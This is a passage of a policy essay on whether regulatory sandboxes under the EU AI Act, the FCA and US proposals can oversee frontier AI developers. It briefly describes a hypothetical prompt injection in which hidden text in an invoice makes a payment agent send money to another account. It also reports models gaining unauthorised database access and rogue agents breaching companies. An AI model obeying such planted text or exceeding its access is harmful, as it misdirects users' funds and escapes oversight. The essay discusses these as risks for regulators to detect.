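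That is a reason for the developer to be cautious, but also for the public to want the test. The developer would have to fix the fault eventually, and it is better to find it with a few volunteers than in a working court.

#### Liability

A participant remains liable for harm to other people during a test. If an experimental recruitment tool unlawfully rejected qualified applicants, they could sue even if the authority had approved the test plan. The Regulatory Review reports criticism that this liability may deter developers from joining.

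However, companies face this liability outside the sandbox too. Article 60 makes them liable for damage in tests there, and ordinary liability law applies after launch. The criticism is therefore that the sandbox fails to remove an existing risk, but removing it would leave the people harmed to bear the cost. Ahern suggests compulsory insurance instead, which would protect them while making the company's costs more predictable.

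A frontier developer can pay a claim that would bankrupt a startup, but its wealth and fame make it more attractive to sue.

#### Delay

If the authority takes three months to decide on an application and the test lasts six, the developer will finish nine months after applying. A developer that releases a new model every four months would have released two by then. The authority's findings might describe a system the developer no longer planned to sell, although lessons about consent or human oversight would still be useful.

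Ahern cites OECD advice that sandboxes suit the last stages of development, not early experiments. By then, a company with its own lawyers may be ready to launch without one.

If the developer expected a product to bring in €500 million a year, or 1% of its €50 billion turnover, a nine-month delay would cost it about €375 million in sales. The loss would be much smaller if the product needed nine months of legal and technical work anyway, since it could do that work during the test. The developer could also launch outside the EU in the meantime.

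### How much protection from fines is worth

The strongest argument for a large company to enter is Article 57(12) of the AI Act. It bars authorities from fining a participant for breaking the Act if the participant keeps to its sandbox plan and terms and follows the authority's guidance in good faith.

Under Article 99, the highest fine for breaking most duties on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face whichever is higher, and SMEs face whichever is lower. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, and an SME with a turnover of €2 million, the limits are:

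- Developer: 3% × €50 billion = €1.5 billion, which is higher than €15 million.
- SME: 3% × €2 million = €60,000, which is lower than €15 million.

In theory, the protection is worth up to 25,000 times as much to the developer as to the startup, although fines for both are capped at 3% of turnover. A startup with no sales might gain nothing from it, because its cap would be zero. If fines were the main concern, frontier developers should be the most eager to apply.

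The sandbox could protect the developer from a fine of up to €1.5 billion, but only at a time when it was unlikely to face one. Genicot points out that the Act's requirements, and the fines for breaking them, apply only once a system is on the market or in use, and sandbox tests take place before then. The developer would lose the protection at launch, when most of its duties begin.

Some rules apply earlier, including the conditions for real-world tests, but a company that follows an approved plan is unlikely to break them. The protection is fair to participants, but it mainly helps in the unusual case where the plan or the authority's guidance turns out to be wrong.

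The protection from fines probably does not cover the developer's duties as a model provider either. Article 101 gives the Commission a separate power to fine model providers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. A national authority cannot supervise those duties, so following its guidance is unlikely to protect a company from a Commission fine. If the AI Office opened a Union-level sandbox, it might protect participants from fines over their systems, but again only for the test. Article 101 also does not reduce the maximum fine for SMEs. A small laboratory with no sales could be fined up to €15 million over its model, even though its maximum fine over a high-risk system would be zero.

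The protection could be more valuable under other laws, because data protection law applies to a test from the first day. Its maximum fine for the most serious breaches is 4% of turnover, or €2 billion for the developer. Article 57(12) rules out fines under another law if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the test and gave guidance on compliance. But Genicot doubts that the AI Act can always limit authorities' powers under other laws. He argues that legislators would need to amend those laws to make the protection reliable, so a cautious company would not count on it.

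By a rough calculation, the protection might be worth little. If the developer would otherwise have a 1% chance of a fine during the test, and the fine would be €150 million, a tenth of the maximum, the expected saving would be €1.5 million. The product that brings in €500 million a year would earn about €1.4 million a day, so a delay of little more than a day would lose as much in sales as the protection saves. Under the same assumptions, the SME's expected saving would be €60.

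The result depends on the assumed chance of a fine. At 20%, the developer's expected saving would be €30 million, about three weeks of sales. But 20% seems far too high for a period in which most duties do not yet apply.

### When it might still be worth entering

Ahern suggests that companies may also gain from working with regulators while the rules are still taking shape. A frontier developer could explain its technology and learn early how officials interpret the law. This could be worth more to it than to a startup, because one favourable interpretation might apply to many of its products. The public would have reason to be wary if the main result of its participation was influence over the rules.

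Companies may also worry about missing a risk that a court or regulator later decides they should have foreseen. A sandbox gives them a second opinion, although the authority may know less about a frontier model than its developer. An exit report could reassure cautious customers, such as courts and hospitals.

These benefits are greatest when the developer enters a field where it has no experience and the law is unclear to everyone. That describes the research assistant for judges, but not the general-purpose model it runs on, which accounts for most of the developer's influence and risk.

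The table compares the frontier developer with a startup that has a turnover of €2 million and one high-risk product, built on a licensed model. Both are considering whether to enter a national sandbox under the AI Act.

| | Startup | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible gains** | | |
| Guidance | Covers its main product and replaces some paid advice | Covers few of its products and cannot settle its duties as a model provider |
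| Relief from rules | Very little | Very little, and it needs no licence to release a model |
| Exit report | May speed up an outside assessment and reassure customers and investors | May speed up an outside assessment, but investors already know the company |
| Protection from fines | Up to €60,000, when few duties apply | Up to €1.5 billion, when few duties apply |
| **Possible costs** | | |
| Disclosure | May reveal how its only product works | May reveal valuable secrets, some of which regulators could demand later |
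| Suspension | Could end the business | Stops one product but may prompt questions about the model |
| Liability | One large claim could bankrupt it | It can pay, but is a more attractive target |
| Delay | Small if it needs the time to learn the rules | Large if the product is otherwise ready to launch |
| Fees and staff | Normally free, but takes a large share of staff time | May have to pay the authority's costs, which it can easily afford |

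## When large companies do enter

Some large companies have entered sandboxes, and at least one has returned for a second test. The banks and insurers in the FCA's schemes mostly wanted help getting their own managers to approve a new product, or a quick way to try out a startup's technology. Other established companies, such as the Korean banks that wanted to use generative AI, needed an exemption from a rule that blocked their product. A frontier developer could have similar reasons if it moved into finance or medicine.

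### Banks and insurers in the FCA's first cohorts

Large firms were a small minority in the FCA's early cohorts. Incumbents also made up only 6% of the firms with payment products that applied to the FCA's innovation services up to the end of 2023, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*.

The FCA reported in 2017 that taking part in its sandbox had sped up larger firms' internal approval and product development. It did not measure the time saved or explain why, but a likely reason is that a test is easier to approve than a launch. A bank's risk, legal and compliance teams may all have to agree before a new app goes out to a million customers. In a sandbox, they only have to approve a trial with a few hundred customers and an exit plan, and the regulator has already seen the design. Some large firms later offered the products they had tested to the rest of their customers.

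Large firms also used the sandbox to try out startups' products. In the savings test, a bank shared account data with a small technology company and got working software without having to develop it. Some large firms told the FCA that setting up such a test had shown them how to improve their procedures for taking on startups as suppliers.

Insurers had a similar problem with startups like Laka. The FCA found that large insurers struggled to fit unusual products into their existing risk limits and purchasing rules, although some were willing to try. A sandbox test keeps the number of policies small, which limits what the insurer can lose.

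In many of these tests, the startup was the sandbox participant and the large firm was its partner. Large firms can therefore get much of the benefit without applying, and lists of participants understate how often they are involved.

### AI Live Testing

Large firms are much more prominent in AI Live Testing, which the FCA launched in 2025 for companies ready to use AI with real customers. Like a sandbox, it offers a supervised, time-limited test with guidance and possible relief from rules, though the FCA does not call it one.

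The first group had seven members: the banks NatWest, Santander and Monzo, the pensions provider Scottish Widows, the lender Gain Credit, the home insurance company Homeprotect, and Snorkl (Tuahene, *NatWest, Santander and Monzo join FCA AI testing group*, 3 December 2025). Many of their products were for consumers. According to the FCA, firms were testing AI that could help people deal with debts, give financial advice, handle complaints or improve customers' spending and saving decisions.

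According to *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* (Jones, 2026), the FCA announced the second group in April 2026. It consists of Barclays, UBS, the credit-data company Experian, the payments company GoCardless, Aereve, Coadjute, Palindrome and Scottish Widows, which was also in the first group. The FCA lists uses including support for investors, explanations of credit scores, payments by AI agents, identity checks and money laundering detection. It expects testing to finish by the end of 2026 and plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

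The two groups contain 14 different companies, and at least six of them are large: Barclays, Experian, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and UBS. None is a frontier developer. They want to use AI in businesses that are already regulated, whether or not they trained the model themselves.

The admission rules suit such companies. Under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, an applicant must have a well-developed product, have already done some testing, and plan to launch within months. If the product involves regulated activities, the FCA expects the company to hold the necessary licence. Applicants don't have to show that they need support, so a large compliance department does not count against them. The selection panel also tries to include both smaller and larger firms, so the number of banks reflects the FCA's choices as well as the banks' interest.

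A participant first discusses the product and its risks with the FCA and Advai, a company that specialises in testing AI. They then check whether the participant's plans for testing and monitoring address those risks. Finally, the participant runs the system with real customers, and all three assess the results. The FCA may give individual guidance or waive a rule, but it does not certify the product.

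### Why a licensed bank would want its regulator's help

Before the scheme began, the FCA asked for views on it and received 67 responses. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) describes AI projects that worked technically but never reached customers, partly because firms were unsure how the rules applied. Some firms did not want to be the first to use AI in a sensitive area.

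Senior managers at British financial firms may also worry about being held personally accountable, which can happen if they fail to take "reasonable steps" to prevent a breach in their area. A few respondents said managers hesitated to approve AI because nobody knew quite what "reasonable steps" meant for it. Testing a system with the FCA gives a manager better evidence of having taken care, though the firm remains responsible for the product.

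AI from outside suppliers makes approval even harder. A bank may have to explain why it refused a loan, but its supplier may be unable or unwilling to say how the model reached the decision or what biases it has. Respondents said firms therefore tended to rely on models they had built themselves. Some suggested that live testing could provide enough assurance by showing that a product reliably gave good results, even if nobody could explain each step inside the model.

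These responses are not participants' accounts of why they applied. Only 15 came from regulated firms. Most of the rest came from organisations such as consultancies, AI specialists, trade associations and universities, some of which could win business from the scheme. Advai itself responded. But NatWest also responded and later took part, and the concerns respondents raised match the help the scheme offers.

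Respondents also asked the FCA to keep live testing separate from its ordinary supervision. A bank presumably does not want a fault it reveals in a voluntary trial to lead to an investigation.

Firms can get some of the benefit of a sandbox by waiting for others to go first. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, which gives examples of good and poor practice and draws on AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox. A bank that stayed out can read the lessons without showing the FCA an unfinished product. But it misses advice about its own system and a chance to influence what the FCA regards as good practice.

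### Federal waivers in the United States

Some American schemes and proposals go beyond guidance and focus on exempting companies from rules that block their products.

The *SANDBOX Act*, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) run a federal sandbox for AI. *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) explained that a company that develops or uses AI could ask for a federal regulation that stood in its way to be waived or modified, so that it could test its product or offer it temporarily.

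The applicant would have to describe the product's benefits and how it would reduce risks to health, safety and consumers. OSTP would coordinate the agencies' evaluation of the request, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. A successful applicant would sign a written agreement and get a two-year waiver. Briefly's *Senator Cruz pitches two-year waiver on AI rules* quotes Cruz telling a Senate hearing that the sandbox was "not a free pass".

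Some deadlines in the process would be as short as 90 days, but a company could extend a two-year waiver to a total of ten years, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*. The programme would end 12 years after it began. A ten-year waiver would be far longer than the FCA's usual six-month test, and long enough for a company to build a business that depended on it.

The bill has not become law. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it. AIP's tracking page, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*, showed no co-sponsors and no further action in June 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

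AI sandbox provisions have also appeared in the CLARITY Act, a bill on digital assets. In August 2026, civil rights, labour and consumer groups asked the Senate to remove them, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026).

### Who would gain most from a waiver

Critics of the SANDBOX Act object mainly that it would weaken protection for the public. In its *Letter opposing S.2750*, the National Consumer Law Center joined other groups in opposing waivers of up to a decade. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* describes the bill as a mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

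A related worry is that the largest developers would benefit most. The cost of applying does not grow much with a company's size, whereas the savings grow with its number of customers. Suppose that an application costs $500,000 in legal and technical work, and that a waiver saves $2 per user a year:

- A startup with 20,000 users would save $80,000 over two years, much less than it spent on the application.
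- A developer with 20 million users would save $80 million.

A large developer could also afford to apply for several waivers at once and to negotiate with several agencies.

If a rule blocks a product altogether, a waiver might decide whether a startup with one product survives, while a large developer could turn to its other products. Regulators could limit the number of users in each test, which would remove much of the large company's advantage. Long waivers without such a limit are the most worrying, because they would let the large company run a normal business under lighter rules.

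Some large developers would have little to ask for. The bill could offer a "powerful tool" to organisations that want to use AI in highly regulated industries, according to the law firm Steptoe's *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*. Hospitals, banks and their suppliers face far more federal rules that an AI product might break than a company that only trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it.

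### State schemes and a legal example

Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can apply to the state's Department of Information Resources to test an AI system for up to 36 months with some state laws waived. State authorities cannot punish the company for breaking those laws during the test. In return, the company reports every quarter on how the system is performing and reducing risks. The state cannot waive the Act's bans, such as the one on AI designed to encourage self-harm. Utah also grants AI companies temporary relief from state rules, but neither state can waive federal law.

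Utah's sandbox for legal services shows how an exemption can attract a company that is no longer a startup. Most American states bar nonlawyers from owning a law firm or sharing in its fees. The rule is meant to keep investors from influencing legal advice, but it also prevents an ordinary company from employing lawyers to advise its customers. In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court, which regulates the state's lawyers, opened a sandbox in which it could relax this rule.

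Rocket Lawyer, which had sold legal documents online for about 12 years, was one of the first companies to enter Utah's sandbox. It already had customers, investors and a well-known name, so it did not need the sandbox to gain them. It wanted lawyers on its own staff to advise customers in the state, and guidance could not have made that lawful under the ordinary rule.

Rocket Lawyer's case depended on a rule that blocked its product, a regulator that could lift it, and a service the company could try in one state. The Korean banks' generative AI services met the same three conditions. Without all three, a company cannot get a useful exemption from a sandbox. It might still enter if the law is unclear and its managers want reassurance before a launch, which seems to be why NatWest and Barclays entered.

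### A frontier developer that moves money

A frontier developer's general-purpose model usually fails the first condition, but a financial product built on the model might meet it.

In November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for companies that build AI agents, software that can carry out tasks for a user. It is aimed at technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. A company may need a licence if its agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). It cannot avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider. The FCA is already talking to companies that plan to offer personal agents to British consumers. Some products will need authorisation from the start, while others may need it only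 as they develop (also reported in Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

A frontier developer could meet all three conditions. Suppose it wants its chatbot to move users' spare cash into savings accounts but has no British financial licence. It could then be in the same position as Laka before its test. The FCA could give it a restricted authorisation, and the developer could switch the feature on for 2,000 invited users while everyone else kept the ordinary chatbot.

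The developer would probably apply to the Regulatory Sandbox rather than AI Live Testing. AI Live Testing is open to companies that provide AI models "material to financial services", which could include a frontier developer, but the FCA expects applicants to hold any licence they need. The developer's application to the Regulatory Sandbox would be stronger because it has no existing FCA supervisor, but weaker because it has a large legal department.

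A frontier developer would also have alternatives that a startup lacks. It could pay for a full licence application, buy a company that already has a licence, or supply its agent to a bank. The bank would hold the licence and, as Stan notes, remain fully responsible for AI from outside suppliers. If the bank then entered AI Live Testing with the agent, the developer would again be a supplier rather than a participant.

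The developer could also leave the last step to the user, since a chatbot that explains savings accounts but moves no money may need no licence. The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated financial advice, according to Fatchett's opinion piece *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), which argues that this conclusion needs serious scrutiny. As long as the FCA holds that position, a developer can offer a lot of help with money without entering a sandbox.

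Frontier developers would have a much stronger reason to apply to a sandbox if the government extended the licensing rules to more of the financial guidance that general-purpose language models give. Retail Banker International described proposals for the FCA to examine the effects of this guidance. The findings would inform the Treasury's work on which activities need regulation.

### A frontier developer that treats patients

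A health product is more likely to fail the second condition, because several authorities may regulate it. Suppose the developer builds an assistant that renews patients' prescriptions without a doctor's approval. American states decide who may prescribe medicines, so a state could relax its prescribing rules for a test, as Utah has for a startup called Doctronic. But if the assistant also counted as a medical device under federal law, the state could not waive the federal requirements. A federal scheme like the SANDBOX Act might provide that waiver, but an EU sandbox could not, because it can give so little relief from the rules.

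The third condition is hard to meet in medicine. The developer could easily run a trial with 500 patients at one clinic. But if the assistant seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, there would be about a 95% chance (0.9999⁵⁰⁰) of seeing no such harm in the trial. A launch to ten million patients would then seriously harm about 1,000 of them. A small trial could show whether patients understood the assistant and whether it caught common errors, but the regulator would need much more evidence before it let a company with millions of users offer the assistant to all of them.

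## Whether sandboxes can oversee frontier models

A trial of a frontier developer's banking agent or medical assistant would show a regulator how one product behaves. Overseeing the developer's models is a much larger task, and there is a simple argument that sandboxes cannot do it:

1. To oversee frontier AI, regulators must reach the developers whose models carry the largest risks.
2. No company has to enter a sandbox.
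3. Those developers have little reason to enter one.
4. Sandboxes therefore neither constrain those developers nor give regulators information about them.

The argument combines claims from several writers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) support step 1 in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* by arguing that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Ahern stresses that entry into sandboxes is optional and reports why well-resourced companies may stay out. Allen argues that voluntary entry distorts what regulators learn. But Allen writes about sandboxes for finance and AI in general, and Ahern about the EU's sandboxes for high-risk systems, so the conclusion about frontier models is an inference from their work.

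### Which risks require oversight of the developer

Step 1 is true of some risks but not others. Suppose a startup's recruitment tool rejects qualified older applicants. The fault might lie in the language model, the startup's instructions or the employer's records. Whatever the cause, a regulator can tell the startup to fix the tool or stop selling it, without involving the company that trained the model. Lorica (2026) prefers this approach in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* and would by default use existing laws to govern AI applications in each industry.

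Other risks arise before there is a product to regulate. A developer might train a model that can break into computer systems, or use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's frontier AI law. Some proposals would make developers evaluate their internal models before using them to build successors. Lorica finds this more practical than a ban on self-improving AI, but asks who would set the criteria. A regulator could not enforce such a rule through a startup, because the startup never has the developer's internal model.

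Regulators need to reach the developer to deal with risks from training, internal use and model abilities that any customer could misuse, but not every regulatory tool has to do this. A government could use sandboxes for products and other rules for developers.

### Frontier developers do join voluntary schemes

Step 2 describes the current law correctly. The AI Act does not require any provider to use a sandbox, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out. But frontier developers sometimes join schemes they don't have to. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and strong internal controls.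 The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

The United States also has a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finalised it in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government still had not published it a month later, so outsiders could not judge how demanding the tests were.

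Since frontier developers join some voluntary schemes, the argument depends heavily on step 3. That step is well supported for national sandboxes under the AI Act, which offer these developers little, but it need not hold for every sandbox. Singapore designed its 2023 sandbox around companies that train models, and Anthropic and Google joined.

Another weakness of voluntary entry is that a developer that does join can choose what to submit. It could submit an AI research assistant for judges, cooperate fully, and keep its most capable model out of the trial. The regulator would then learn nothing new about the model that worried it.

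### What regulators do not learn

According to Allen, regulators learn nothing from sandboxes about companies that have designed their products to comply fully with existing law, and so don't need a sandbox, or about companies that claim the law does not apply to them.

A frontier developer might believe that its model complies with the AI Act because it follows the EU code of practice, and that its chatbot's comments on savings accounts fall outside financial regulation, which is the FCA's current position. A regulator would want to know whether the developer was right on both points, but the developer would have no question to bring to a sandbox.

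This gap can be large even when a sandbox admits a typical group of startups. Suppose 90 startups and ten large companies offer AI agents that pay household bills. Each startup has 1,000 users and each large company has a million. A sandbox that tests ten of the startups covers 10% of the companies but only about 0.1% of the users. Even if those ten represented all 90 perfectly, the results would apply directly to less than 1% of users.

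Allen accepts that knowledge from such a skewed sample may still be valuable, but doubts that a sandbox is the only or best way to get it. Regulators can also learn by talking to companies informally. For frontier developers, some governments rely on disclosure instead. According to GovAI, California's law lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind them. It also gives public bodies power to check developers' claims. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

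*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Office monitors general-purpose models directly. A developer that avoids every sandbox still has its duties under the AI Act. Step 4 therefore concerns only sandboxes and would be wrong if applied to regulation as a whole.

### If frontier developers did enter

A sandbox could be useful for overseeing frontier developers, and their absence does not show that it would fail if they came. Buscemi and colleagues report the OECD's view that live tests can provide insights that are hard to get from consultations and pilot projects. If a frontier developer tested a payment agent on 2,000 customers, a regulator could see whether the customers noticed when the agent misread an instruction. The developer could not learn this from tests on its own computers. Governments can also build the necessary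 expertise, since British and American institutes have tested frontier models before release.

However, a sandbox could also go wrong in ways that matter more with a frontier developer than with a small startup.

#### Regulators as champions

Regulatory capture means that a regulator puts an industry's interests before the public's. It can happen without bribery. In what Allen calls "cognitive capture", a regulator gets most of its information from companies and gradually adopts their view of the world. Complex technology makes this more likely, especially if the regulator has few experts of its own.

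A sandbox adds to the problem because the regulator chose the company and feels partly responsible for its success. Allen, using Ahern's term, warns that the regulator may become a "cheerleader" for the company. It may also be reluctant to share what it learns with regulators running trials of other companies.

This danger could be greater with a frontier developer. An authority that had announced the arrival of a famous AI company might find it awkward to suspend the test months later. The authority would also depend on the developer to explain a model that few outsiders understood.

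The evidence for this is weaker than the reasoning. Allen cites research by the law professor Doug Sarro on how Canadian regulators used sandboxes to supervise crypto trading platforms. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one from traditional finance or had already caused serious, public harm. Regulatory capture could explain this, but so could the difficulty of spotting a new kind of risk. Either problem would also make it harder for a regulator to oversee frontier models.

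Capture can also happen outside sandboxes. For example, a public institute that relies on developers for voluntary access to their models has a reason not to offend them. Regulators can reduce the risk by consulting independent researchers and consumer groups, and by separating the staff who help a company from those who may have to penalize it.

#### Too few staff

Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for a 2019 report by UNSGSA and CCAF, which Allen quotes, had significantly underestimated the resources they would need to run a sandbox. Central Banking's *UN report questions value of fintech sandboxes* summarised the report as finding regulators "unprepared". The interviews concerned financial sandboxes, so they are only indirect evidence about AI, but a frontier model would probably be harder to examine than a budgeting app.

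Ahern expects AI sandboxes to need just as much hands-on supervision, and staff who understand the technology, product safety, ethics and fundamental rights. If officials cannot follow the technical details, companies may lose trust in the scheme. In May 2026 only one of the EU's 27 member states had a working AI sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review, although staffing was not the only cause of the slow start.

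The AI Office may be better placed to oversee frontier models. The 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council of the European Union require it to have adequate resources to enforce the AI Act, and their preamble calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. Both passages leave the amount of resources and staff to the EU's budget process.

#### One model, many countries

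A developer usually releases a model in many countries, while most sandboxes cover only one. The Global Financial Innovation Network, an international group of financial regulators, has tried to run trials across borders. Its first round received 38 applications. Applicants had to meet the entry conditions of every country in which they wanted to test. Nine did, and two of them reached a live test. Allen wrote in 2025 that there had been no second round.

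Because of these problems, a sandbox would probably struggle to oversee a frontier developer, though it wouldn't necessarily fail. No national sandbox under the AI Act has tried yet.

### Frontier models inside startups' products

The best reply to the argument is that frontier models are already in sandboxes, because many startups build their products on them. A regulator who tests such a product also observes the model in use. According to The Regulatory Review, supporters of sandboxes make a more general version of this point, that regulators can watch AI systems in operation and learn where the risks appear.

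Suppose a startup's agent pays invoices for small businesses. During a trial, someone hides text in an invoice telling the agent to send the money to a different account, and the agent obeys. The regulator has learned something important about how the model handles untrusted documents, and the model's developer may never have tested it with real invoices.

One such failure could be the fault of the model or of the startup, which may have written poor instructions or given the agent too much access to the bank account. The regulator could ask the startup to repeat the test with better instructions, and then with a different model. If several startups had the same problem with the same model, the model would be the more likely cause.

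Combining trials would also help regulators find rare faults. If a model makes a certain dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 tasks, a trial of 2,000 tasks has about an 18% chance of revealing it. Twenty such trials, totalling 40,000 tasks, would have a 98% chance. This assumes the mistake is equally likely in every product and that somebody recognises it each time.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that what one company learns is too small a signal to change the rules, so other bodies have to collect evidence from many companies and pass it up to the Commission. Under the AI Act, national authorities can do this through their annual reports to the AI Office, in which they can recommend changes to the Act. But the Act does not specifically require those reports to identify the model behind each product, and a fault found in January might not appear in a report until the following year,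 by which time the developer might have replaced the model.

Even perfect reporting would leave a great deal out:

- Other abilities: a trial of an invoice agent would not show whether the same model could help someone write malware.
- Training: a startup that rents access to a model usually can't inspect its training data or weights.
- Unreleased models: startups cannot build on a model that the developer uses only internally.
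- Changes: the developer may update the model or its safeguards after the trial.

The AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release makes some of these gaps harder to fill. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

A national authority can respond to a sandbox finding by telling a startup to restrict its agent's access to a bank account, but it cannot order the developer of the underlying model to retrain it. A useful finding therefore has to reach the AI Office before anyone can demand a change to the model.

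This reply shows that regulators can learn something about frontier models from sandboxes, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim that they learn little about frontier developers.

### Making entry compulsory

A government could require frontier developers to enter a sandbox rather than rely on them to volunteer. It would then have to decide what happens to a developer whose model does badly.

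If the developer could not release the model until the regulator was satisfied, the scheme would be a form of licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a system for frontier AI and calls it "approval regulation". New drugs are regulated similarly, since a company cannot sell them until a regulator approves them. If the developer could release the model whatever the test results, the scheme would be mandatory testing.

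Either might be good policy, but neither would much resemble the FCA sandbox that helped Laka sell bicycle insurance. A company that applies to that sandbox can usually get more help by being open about its problems, whereas a company that has to take part has more reason to disclose only what the law requires. The regulator would therefore need powers to obtain documents, examine the model and punish false answers. In the EU, the Commission can already demand information about models and access to them, so compulsory sandbox entry might add little.

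Compulsion also faces political resistance. In December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds warned that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas. The same objection would apply to compulsory entry into a British sandbox, but it would be weaker in the United States, where several leading developers are based.

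### Attracting developers instead

Regulators could instead offer frontier developers stronger incentives to enter sandboxes. The most obvious incentive is relief from rules, but a waiver that mattered to a frontier developer might have to remove a rule that the regulator wanted to enforce. The regulator would then learn more about the developer but lose some of its power to act on what it learned.

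Allen also cites the scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy, who argue that the case for loosening rules is strongest in fields with little innovation. Legal services may be such a field, but AI is not.

Other incentives would require the public to give up less. A regulator could promise quick answers, strict confidentiality, or an exit report that other authorities had to take more seriously. These might persuade a developer to bring in a product it was unsure about, but would be unlikely to persuade it to reveal a model it preferred to keep private.

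The Union-level sandbox is more promising, because the AI Office, which enforces the rules on models, would run it. If a trial of a developer's chatbot revealed a fault in the underlying model, the AI Office would already know about it and could act. But this could put developers off, since they would be showing unfinished products to their main EU regulator. The AI Office might need to promise not to use a trial to look for violations, and broader promises would make the trial less useful for oversight.

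Even if frontier developers entered the sandbox, the AI Office would get a closer view only of how their products behave in use, not of their training runs or unreleased models.

### A tool built for another purpose

Nobody designed sandboxes to oversee frontier developers, so it may be unfair to criticise them for failing to do it. The FCA wanted its sandbox to help new companies reach the market, and the AI Act's sandboxes mainly help companies prepare high-risk products to meet the Act's requirements. A sandbox full of startups with recruitment tools and medical software serves those aims.

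This defence is weaker on learning than on enforcement. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the AI Act, points out that "evidence-based regulatory learning" is one of the official aims of the Act's sandboxes. Most European financial regulators with a sandbox put learning first. If regulators justify a sandbox by what they learn from it, it is fair to ask which companies they are not learning about.

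The defence also fails if a government presents its sandbox as a safeguard against the risks of frontier AI. According to The Regulatory Review, critics complain that sandboxes can create an appearance of legitimate regulation without dealing with risks to the wider system. Sandboxes also take up staff time. A startup's customers may well benefit when an official spends six months on its product, but the official cannot spend those months examining a frontier model.

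### The version of the argument that survives

The argument that sandboxes cannot oversee frontier models is stronger when it rests mainly on what sandboxes test rather than on who enters them. If every frontier developer entered a product in a national AI sandbox, the regulator would learn how those products behaved with a limited number of users. It would still have no authority over the models, and might learn nothing about how the developers trained them or used them internally.

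A voluntary sandbox for AI products therefore cannot be a government's main way of overseeing frontier developers, even if the incentives changed and the developers became keen to take part. A compulsory scheme that tested the models themselves could be, but it would in effect be licensing or mandatory testing.

Sandboxes can be of some use in overseeing frontier models even if no frontier developer applies, because they can reveal faults that appear only when people use a model for real work. Authorities could record which model and version each participant used, compare failures across trials, and report serious ones to the AI Office immediately.
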